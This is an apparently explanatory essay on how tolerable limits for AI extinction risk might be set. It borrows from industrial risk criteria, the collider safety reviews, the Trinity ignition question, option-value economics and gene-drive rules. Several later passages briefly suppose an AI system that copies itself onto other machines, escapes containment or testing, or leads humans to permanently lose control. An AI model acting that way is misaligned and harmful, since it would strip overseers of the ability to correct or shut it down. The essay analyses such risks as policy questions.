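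One candidate is the loss of any chance to recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic risks, which might affect a tenth of the world's population, from existential risks, which would permanently deprive humanity of its potential. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, but Europe recovered. After an extinction, nobody could rebuild or learn from the mistake. Chemical regulation depends heavily on such learning. TU Delft says that accidents strongly drove the development of the Dutch policy. Permanence also matters for harms far smaller than extinction, so it is separate from scale.

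Grey and Segerie also count a totalitarian regime that can never be removed as an existential risk. Such a regime might take power with few deaths, and would then hardly show up on a societal-risk curve.

The other candidate is the loss of future people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only the total war would end a history that might otherwise last a very long time. If humanity would otherwise survive for another million years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. With a slope of −1, an analyst who counted each of those lives the same as a present death would make the limit stricter by a further factor of about 12,500.

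Many philosophers reject that count. On one common view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist are not victims. The harm of extinction would then be 8 billion deaths and the loss of whatever the living hoped would outlast them. People who value future lives may still hesitate to give full weight to lives that depend on a guess about the next million years. HSE acknowledged a milder form of this difficulty in 2001, when it found no general agreement on how much weight to give the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations.

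If Parfit was right, no smooth line can represent the loss. A line with a slope of −2 tightens the limit by only about 2.5% between 7.9 billion deaths and 8 billion, but he would have seen most of the harm in that last step. Extinction would therefore need its own limit. Although HSE says that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are, a workable rule would need a threshold above zero, as Hong Kong's rule on 1,000 deaths has. Almost any policy on AI, including a decision to do without it, leaves some chance of extinction from one cause or another.

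### Which precedents are too small

Limits on individual risk and on accidents at single sites cover too few deaths to apply directly to extinction, but they can serve as ceilings. If a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 50 deaths is intolerable, the same chance of 8 billion deaths should be too, unless AI's benefits or some other difference justifies a looser limit. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of limits for buildings, dams, aircraft and other hazards, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that many people are too comfortable with high probabilities of extinction. The comparison supports a limit for extinction below those in the list. How far below depends on how steeply limits should fall as the death toll grows, on the value of future lives and on what people would gain by taking the risk.

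Industrial precedents are large enough to compare with smaller AI disasters. OpenAI's governance framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths, almost exactly the size for which HSE wrote its criterion. xAI's published threshold was 100 deaths, for which the British limit would be 1 in 10,000 per year at a slope of −1 and 1 in 20,000 at a slope of −2. The choice of slope makes little difference at this scale, so a debate about borrowing the British figure could focus on whether an AI developer resembles a chemical site in other ways.

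## Particle colliders as a precedent for extinction risk

Risk limits for industrial sites only cover accidents that kill up to around a thousand people, and there are few precedents for extinction risk. In *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, AI Impacts found only five cases, including the first atomic bomb, early genetic engineering and AI. Another was a particle collider. Before switching it on, physicists published a detailed assessment of whether it could destroy the Earth.

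The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. In 1999, after press reports that it might create a black hole, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the possible disasters. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*.

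### The feared events

Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak, by a factor of about 10²², to turn the compressed matter into a black hole that could swallow the Earth.

Another fear was *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. A violent enough disturbance might tip it into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

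The reviewers worried most about *strangelets*, which are small lumps of strange matter. Ordinary atomic nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter, which nobody has observed, would also contain strange quarks and might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb positively charged nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would collect electrons and behave like an unusual atom.

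A disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough to settle in surrounding material, those lumps had a negative charge, and the collider could make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. They compared making a strangelet at RHIC to making an ice cube in a furnace, because strangelets would be cold and fragile and the collisions are extremely hot. Extrapolating from earlier experiments, they put the chance that RHIC would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 in 10³⁵. This theoretical case was their main reason for calling RHIC safe, but the theory of strange matter is incomplete, so they also looked for evidence that depended on it less.

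### Cosmic rays, the Moon and the stars

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, and they have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years. If collisions like RHIC's could destroy a world, some of these natural collisions should already have done so.

The evidence that RHIC would not cause vacuum decay looks very strong. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions of iron nuclei have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us, whereas RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound of 2 in 10³⁶ on the risk. The bound for gold nuclei, which are rarer in space, is 2 in 10²⁶.

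To put a bound on the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked at the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. It has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, though mostly at lower energies than RHIC's. This implied that the risk over RHIC's lifetime was below either 2 in 100 billion or 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions. If making strangelets required gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy, the Moon's survival gave no useful bound.

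The Moon argument also has a gap. RHIC's beams collide head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A strangelet created by a cosmic ray hitting the stationary Moon would keep moving at high speed and probably shatter against other nuclei. The Moon might therefore have survived even if RHIC's slower strangelets would be deadly.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, closed this loophole by considering pairs of cosmic rays that happen to meet head-on in space:

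1. Such meetings are rare, but the gas that forms a typical star has been the site of about 10¹⁶ of them.
2. Any slow strangelets they made would drift with the gas and end up in the star.
3. A strangelet would consume the star and release at least as much energy as a supernova.
4. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. If strangelets cause fewer than half of these, the chance of making one is below 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision.
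5. RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would then carry a total risk below 2 in 100 million.

This argument would also fail if a strangelet lasted the ten-millionth of a second or so it would need to start growing at RHIC, but decayed long before a star could form around it. Jaffe and colleagues considered this scenario contrived, but conceded that no bound based purely on observation was completely satisfactory.

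### Kent's objection and the replies

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that the bound does not support this claim. The bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years is 2 in a billion per year. If the true risk were that high, running RHIC for 500 million years would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

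Kent's main objection was that the bound is not small when multiplied by the number of people who would die. With 6 billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. The weakest Moon bound amounts to 60,000. Kent stressed that these were upper bounds and that the true risk might well be zero. But a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would be willing to proceed with a risk that high. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public.

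Kent then borrowed a limit from radioactive waste. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of disposal sites to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below 1 in a million per year. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people, which gives 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing by the world's population of 6 billion gives a limit on extinction risk of roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. Counting the 10¹⁷ people who might live during the Earth's remaining billion years would tighten it to 1 in 10²².

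Kent used the same risk-neutral reasoning as a societal-risk curve with a slope of −1, yet HSE's criterion for industrial sites, when extended to extinction, gave a limit over 1,000 times looser than Kent's. The limits differ because they start from different precedents. HSE's figure is the point at which the risk from a large industrial site becomes intolerable, whereas Kent started from the point at which a waste operator may stop reducing a much smaller risk.

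The Brookhaven reviewers made some concessions to Kent's criticism. The first version of their review had said that bounds as weak as 1 in 5,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". In the revised version they removed such claims, tightened the bounds tenfold and stated that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent thought this an adequate scientific correction, but he understood that the US government had authorised the experiments on the basis of the original version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in October 2002.

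De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd". But regulators routinely multiply small probabilities by numbers of deaths, as in the ALARP calculation for a nuclear plant. A better objection is that Kent ignored the benefits of the research, though he accepted that a cost-benefit analysis might justify a looser limit than 1 in 10¹⁵. The laboratory would then have to argue that the knowledge was worth the risk, rather than that the risk was negligible.

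Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion per year. The bound on collider risk from Dar and colleagues would narrowly fail this test. Like a limit based on background radiation, the test uses an unavoidable risk to justify an avoidable one. Kent objected that an industry could not justify killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

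### Later bounds

Survival is also weak evidence of safety because nobody can observe a place where vacuum decay has already happened. People would find themselves on a surviving planet however often it occurred. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to correct for this in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* by using the date of the Earth's formation. If the universe were very dangerous, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck their region. But the Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. Assuming that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, they put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year.

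Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the date is informative only if a catastrophe could also stop planets from forming later. Vacuum decay might do that, but a strangelet that passed through before the solar system existed would not. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the survival of other planets and old stars to bound dangers other than vacuum decay. Kent also noted that on the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, dangerous collisions are 10 times as common in nature as in colliders, rather than 1,000 times, which would weaken the bound to 1 in 10 billion.

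CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which reaches much higher energies than RHIC, prompted another review. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. They also gave several arguments that the LHC would not create a dangerous black hole. Well-established physics implies that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not evaporate but had an electric charge, the Earth would already have stopped billions like it without harm. If it was stable and neutral, cosmic rays would have produced others in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, and a dangerous kind would have destroyed those stars long ago. They also argued that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to produce strangelets.

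The LHC reviewers found "no conceivable danger" and gave no probability. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, did mention a figure below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure like 1 in 10⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall probability also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

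P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million, which makes the overall risk about 1,000 times the reported figure. Lowering the report's own estimate further would barely change the overall risk.

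Ord and colleagues thought a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw was, if anything, optimistic. One statistical estimate suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The supernova argument about RHIC takes around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the argument would be 0.3%, which is 150,000 times the risk estimated from it.

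The collider reviews contained flaws. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the survival argument. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that advances in string theory undermined one of the original reasons for thinking existing accelerators could not make black holes.

The weak point in this critique is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is little more than a guess. A mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall. Jaffe and colleagues similarly wrote that loopholes in the Moon and supernova bounds do not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Ord and colleagues replied, in effect, that a low figure still has to be justified. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a serious flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would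 have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no substantive argument for a number that low.

Independent lines of evidence reduce the problem, because several arguments are less likely to fail together than any one of them is to fail alone. Ord and colleagues praised the safety case on black holes for combining arguments in this way, though they did not think it should settle the matter. Their reasoning also doesn't forbid ordinary actions such as dropping a pencil. Doing so might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not doing so, and nobody has a plausible mechanism for either.

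### The Trinity test

An earlier group of physicists reportedly did set a limit on the risk of extinction. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to ignite the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of this was above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths.

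Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, denied any such probability. In 1976 he wrote that ignition was "simply impossible", and he thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, as Horgan (2015) recounts in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and apparently never corrected it, so Kent took the quotation to be genuine. However, Bethe suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure.

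The written analysis gives no probability either. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that a burning region of air would always lose energy faster than fusion could usefully supply it. At the most dangerous temperature, losses exceeded gains by a factor of only about 1.6, but no bomb then under consideration could reach that temperature. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who suspects that Bethe later played down how seriously his colleagues had taken the question. Teller asked another group to redo the analysis before the first hydrogen bomb test.

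Compton's figure of three in a million is a second-hand report of one man's limit, and possibly a misunderstanding. Some retellings, including Horgan's, change it to one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

### How well the comparison fits AI

AI resembles these cases in that it could kill as many people, it puts everyone on Earth at risk, and a small number of people decide whether to go ahead. The people who assessed collider risks also often had an interest in the answer. Four of the five LHC reviewers worked at CERN, and a delay at Brookhaven could have helped CERN, its competitor. AI developers likewise assess their own models while competing with one another.

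It is much harder to extract a number. The figures in circulation measure different things:

| Figure | What it is | Expected deaths with 8 billion people alive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Median opinion on extinction from AI | 400 million |
| 3 in a million | Compton's reported limit for the bomb | 24,000 |
| 2 in 100 million over ten years | Upper bound on RHIC's risk (Dar and colleagues) | At most 160 |
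| 1 in a trillion per year | Upper bound for colliders (Tegmark and Bostrom) | At most 0.008 a year |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ per year | Kent's proposed limit | 0.000008 a year |

No public authority adopted any of these figures as a limit. The collider bounds reflect how much risk the available evidence could rule out, and they would have been different if the Moon's soil contained less iron. Someone who cites 2 in 100 million as the risk that society accepted from colliders is treating a bound on the risk as a decision to accept it, though most of the people at risk never heard of the figure.

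AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bounds do not cover disasters that become possible only with new technology. The closest substitute is the record of earlier AI models, but this is weaker evidence than the record of earlier colliders. Physicists had reasons to think that strangelets become harder to make as collisions get hotter, so safe experiments at lower energies were reassuring about RHIC. With AI, the worry is that danger increases with capability. If it does, we can infer much less about a stronger model from the good behaviour of a weaker one.

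Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore come mainly from opinion. The 5% in the table is the median from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which IT Brew covered in *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that preoccupation with such scenarios distracts from present harms such as discrimination. Even if the median were 1,000 times too high, the corrected figure would still be 2,500 times the RHIC bound.

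Allowing for flawed analysis can meaningfully change an estimate of 1 in a billion only by raising it, but if the reasoning behind an estimate of 5% is wrong, the true figure could easily be lower. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued that imprecise expert judgment is normal in risk management and that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". He suggested about one serious accident per 10 million flights, the rate in commercial aviation, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk, but did not say what would count as a flight for AI.

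The strongest reason to set a looser limit for AI is that its potential benefits are much larger than a collider's. If acceptable risk rose in proportion to benefits, a 5% risk would require AI to be worth 2.5 million times as much as RHIC, even if people had accepted a risk as high as the RHIC bound. If RHIC's discoveries were worth $1 billion, AI would have to be worth $2.5 quadrillion, or roughly twenty years of the world's economic output. Some optimists expect that much. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom AI Impacts quotes, wrote that he might accept a risk as high as 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. That is nearly 7,000 times the limit attributed to Compton, who reportedly thought that even Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity.

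## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A collider disaster would have been both enormous and permanent, but a harm can be one without the other. A recession can hurt millions of people who recover within a few years. Losing a finger is a much smaller harm, but it lasts for life. A change is *irreversible* if nobody can restore the earlier condition, or something equally good, in time to matter and without unbearable sacrifice.

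Irreversibility also differs from persistence, which is how long a harm lasts if people leave it alone. An oil spill might foul a beach for decades, yet a crew could clean it up in a month. Irreversibility differs from delay too. Asbestos causes cancer decades after people inhale it. The delay doesn't make the cancer more permanent, but by the time doctors see the first cases, many other people have inhaled the fibres and nobody can undo their exposure.

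A permanent loss from AI might not begin with a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a world that hands over more and more decisions to AI until people have no realistic way of taking them back. Handing over decisions becomes irreversible when people lose both the right to overrule the system and the means to replace it.

### Irreversible harms and irreversible decisions

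A reversible decision can do irreversible harm. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. The passengers died, but the British authorities were able to reverse the decision to let Comets fly by grounding the others.

An irreversible decision may do no harm. Once a developer publishes an AI model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it cannot recall the copies, even if nobody ever misuses them. It could still withdraw the model if it had let customers use it only through its own servers.

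Catching an irreversible harm afterwards is not enough. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Suppose an agent can delete the only copy of a company's records. A log of the deletions won't bring the records back, so the company has to remove the agent's permission to delete them.

Making an irreversible decision means giving up the chance to respond to later evidence. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats this as a drawback of publishing a model's weights, but one that other considerations can outweigh. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers who are denied a model take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, for instance by stealing one, while defenders such as volunteer software maintainers take 1.43 years, so withholding the model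 delays the defenders longer. But publication also helps casual attackers, who would otherwise have nothing. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and each came out best under some assumptions.

A harm's permanence is fairly easy to include in an ordinary risk calculation, because a permanent illness counts as more years of illness. The lost chance to respond to new evidence is easier to overlook.

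### Quasi-option value

Economists first worked out the value of that chance in the 1970s, while studying wilderness. A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot restore it, but if it waits, it can still build the dam in ten years, when it knows more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that an analysis that ignores the chance to learn overstates the value of building. The French economist Claude Henry independently showed the same thing that year.

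*Quasi-option value* is the gain from delaying an irreversible choice in order to use what is learned in the meantime. The OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that this value requires an opportunity to learn, as well as irreversibility and uncertainty.

Let *b* be the value of going ahead in a later period, which is uncertain today. People who will know *b* before they choose can go ahead only if it is positive. People who will know no more than they do today have to rely on the average. For a yes-or-no choice, the difference between the two is the quasi-option value:

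QOV = E[max(b, 0)] − max(E[b], 0)

Suppose a new technology earns 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it earns nothing in period two and causes a permanent loss of 150 instead.

- **Deploy now:** 10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 150) = 4.
- **Wait, and learn nothing:** Deploying in period two would be worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 150) = −6, so it is better never to deploy, which is worth 0.
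- **Wait, and learn for certain whether it is dangerous:** Deploy only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The quasi-option value is 9 − 0 = 9. A regulator who compared only deploying now (worth 4) with never deploying (worth 0) would deploy, although waiting is worth 9. If the knowledge arrives only with probability *q*, waiting is worth 9*q*, which is more than 4 when *q* exceeds 4/9, or about 44%.

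The net benefit of a pause is 5, because pausing gives up the 4 from deploying now, so an advocate of delay who quotes the 9 as the net benefit overstates it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the "option value" used by investors, associated with the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, measures this net gain, whereas quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, similarly distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole, which is also 5 here.

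The example also shows that the chance to wait lowers the highest acceptable risk. In a now-or-never choice, the regulator compares the expected loss of 15 with expected earnings of 19 over both periods. If waiting one period would settle the question, the regulator should compare the same 15 with only the 10 in earnings that waiting gives up. If the technology would earn 10 a period for 20 periods, and the possible loss were much larger than the total earnings, the option of waiting one period would cut the highest acceptable risk to about a twentieth. The stricter limit applies only while there is more to learn. After that, the quasi-option value is zero, and permanence matters only because it makes the loss larger.

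### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The case for delay therefore depends on whether we can learn about a technology's risks without deploying it. In aviation, much of the learning has come from use. De Havilland tested the Comet's pressurised cabin before the aircraft entered service, but the danger only became clear after two crashes. Investigators then repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a water tank until it split from metal fatigue. Keeping the Comet on the ground for another year might have revealed nothing.

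In the worked case, if the operator can discover the danger only by using the technology, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth 4. If the operator can also withdraw the technology in time to prevent the loss, deploying is worth 19.

A small trial is the obvious compromise between waiting and full deployment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot project as a way to learn while keeping the later choice open. It also cites the condition that such a choice counts as an option only if the possible loss is limited. The table shows why this condition matters, assuming that a trial at 5% of full scale would reveal the danger as surely as full deployment.

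| What reveals the danger | If the technology is dangerous | Deploy fully | 5% trial | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | Permanent loss in proportion to scale | 4 | 8.75 | 9 |
| Use alone | Withdrawal prevents the loss | 19 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Use alone | Permanent loss in proportion to scale | 4 | 8.75 | 0 |
| Use alone | The full permanent loss, however small the trial | 4 | −5.5 | 0 |

Waiting is best only in the top row. Aviation is closest to the second row, although withdrawal cannot save the passengers who die before a grounding. Anyone who applies an aviation limit to an AI system that nobody can recall is using a limit from a hazard where regulators could correct their mistakes. In the bottom row, a trial is worse than doing nothing because it carries the whole risk for a twentieth of the first period's earnings.

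### Organisms that nobody can recall

Someone who thinks irreversibility should decide the reference class might compare AI with the release of organisms that spread on their own. This would exclude some engineered organisms, such as maize, which rarely survives outside farmland, so farmers could get rid of a harmful variety by no longer planting it.

A better example is a *gene drive*, a piece of engineered DNA that passes to nearly all of a carrier's offspring, rather than the usual half, so it can spread through a wild species. In an ideal case, with random mating and no resistance, a gene drive that starts in 1% of a population's gene copies reaches more than 99% of them in nine generations. If it starts in 0.1%, it takes 13 generations, so making the release ten times smaller delays the result by only four.

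A field trial of a spreading organism can accidentally release it. In 1995, Australian scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus on Wardang Island, off the coast of South Australia, when it escaped to the mainland and spread. The government was still considering whether to release it as pest control.

The best-known rules for such organisms contain no number that could be used for AI. The EU's 2001 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms lets developers loosen containment and enlarge a release step by step, only if earlier steps indicate that it is safe to continue. In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found too little evidence to support releasing gene drives into the environment, but backed laboratory research and highly controlled field trials.

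Scientists have gone further with *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems and the viruses that limit ordinary bacteria might not recognise them. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They saw no need to restrict work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

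These precedents support a rule of first learning what you can in containment and releasing only when the evidence is good enough. How well they fit AI depends on how a developer deploys it. Published weights resemble a gene drive in that nobody can recall them, but they spread only if people copy them and run them on suitable computers. An AI system that could copy itself onto other machines and keep running would be a much closer match. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is a poor match, unless it can escape from them or do permanent harm before anyone shuts it down.

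### Economic models of delaying AI

The best-known economic argument for adopting AI slowly assumes that people learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to AI. In their numerical example:

- There is a 20% chance that AI will eventually prove disastrous, and if so, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average.
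- When it arrives, half of the sectors that use AI cannot switch back.
- The damage is between one and five times the output of the affected sectors.

Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years. The best policy is to let AI into the least dangerous sectors first and the rest later. AI reaches every sector after about 40 years if its productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old technology's, and after almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

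In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because the damage from a disaster grows with AI's capabilities. Also, when AI's benefits grow quickly, most of them lie in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

The dates are weak evidence about how long to wait for real AI. The example assumes that AI starts out no more productive than the technology it replaces. With the slower growth rate, AI is only about 13% more productive after 20 years, so early adopters gain little. The example also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses AI or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, because people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption.

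*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces that assumption with learning by use. In its two-period model, the probability of discovering any harm equals the share adopted, so full adoption reveals it for certain. If adoption is reversible, the chance to learn favours faster adoption. Suppose AI earns 10 a period and there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 30 a period until people stop using it. The expected value of the first period is 10 − (0.4 × 30) = −2. There is a 60% chance that AI proves safe and earns 10 in the second period, which adds 0.6 × 10 = 6. Ignoring discounting, adoption is worth −2 + 6 = 4, so a regulator who expects AI to do net harm at first should still try it.

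If adoption is irreversible, a regulator who starts out optimistic about AI should slow adoption so that it can act on bad news. A regulator who starts out pessimistic, and would otherwise not adopt AI at all, may have reason to adopt some of it to learn.

Gans's assumption makes small trials much less useful. A 5% trial would have only a 5% chance of revealing the danger. In the third row of the table above, its value would fall from 8.75 to 0.2, because a trial that revealed no danger would give the regulator too little evidence to justify going further. Gans notes that laboratory tests may also miss harms that emerge only as people change their behaviour, such as students losing motivation because AI can do their assignments.

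*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by using the technology. In its model, a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it, and the firm may know more than the regulator or care less about harm to others. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The result does not determine how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That record supports learning by use when the possible harm is moderate, but not when it is extinction.

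In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to release a new algorithm directly to the public or require limited testing. After a test, the regulator would either release the algorithm or withdraw it. They show that this rule achieves the best outcome for society in their model, but it would not work for a system that could escape from the test or for weights that testers could copy.

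### The costs of waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that irreversibility justifies precaution when the possible loss is also serious. He was answering a common objection, that almost everything is irreversible to some degree. Nobody can take back even a morning spent playing tennis, so a rule against irreversible acts would forbid everything. When the possible loss is serious, society should give something up to keep its options open, and the case for doing so is strongest when the loss would be catastrophic. The weight given to irreversibility then depends partly on scale, so tightening a risk limit once for irreversibility and again for scale could count the same loss twice.

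Sunstein also recognised that precautions can cause irreversible harm. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and a gene drive that suppressed the mosquitoes that carry it might prevent many of those deaths. Waiting for more evidence is irreversible for those who die in the meantime. Climate policy has a similar problem, because much of the carbon dioxide that people emit while they wait will stay in the air for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a climate example in which waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and tipping points are near.

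In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this objection to AI. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. Suppose it would raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it would increase the life expectancy of people alive today unless the chance that it killed everyone were above 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

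Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. Researchers could learn much more during that pause than during an earlier one, because they would have the real system to test. They could do this without deploying the system, provided that it stays contained.

Bostrom's basic model probably overstates the harm of a short pause. In the model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, about three times the actual rate, which is 170,000 deaths a day among 8 billion people. At the model's death rate, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it cuts a 20% risk of catastrophe to about 18%. At the actual rate, a cut to 19.4% would be enough.

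The calculation also leaves out future generations. Replying to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he was examining only the interests of existing people and would not endorse that view all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 and worried that AI might kill him before he turned 65.

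Waiting may also let a rival deploy first. In the worked case, suppose that if one developer waits, a rival deploys the same technology in period one with probability *r*. If one deployment is enough to cause the loss, waiting for certain knowledge is worth 9 − 15*r*, which exceeds the 4 from deploying now only if *r* is below 1/3. A developer that cannot restrain its rivals may therefore have little reason to wait, even if everyone would be better off with all developers waiting.

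*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how much safety a developer could gain before a rival caught up. Its numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that humans would permanently lose control of it. If the leader stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

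In Gan's scenario, the leader uses all its computing power for safety research that year. Because its computing power doubles every six months, the leader can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

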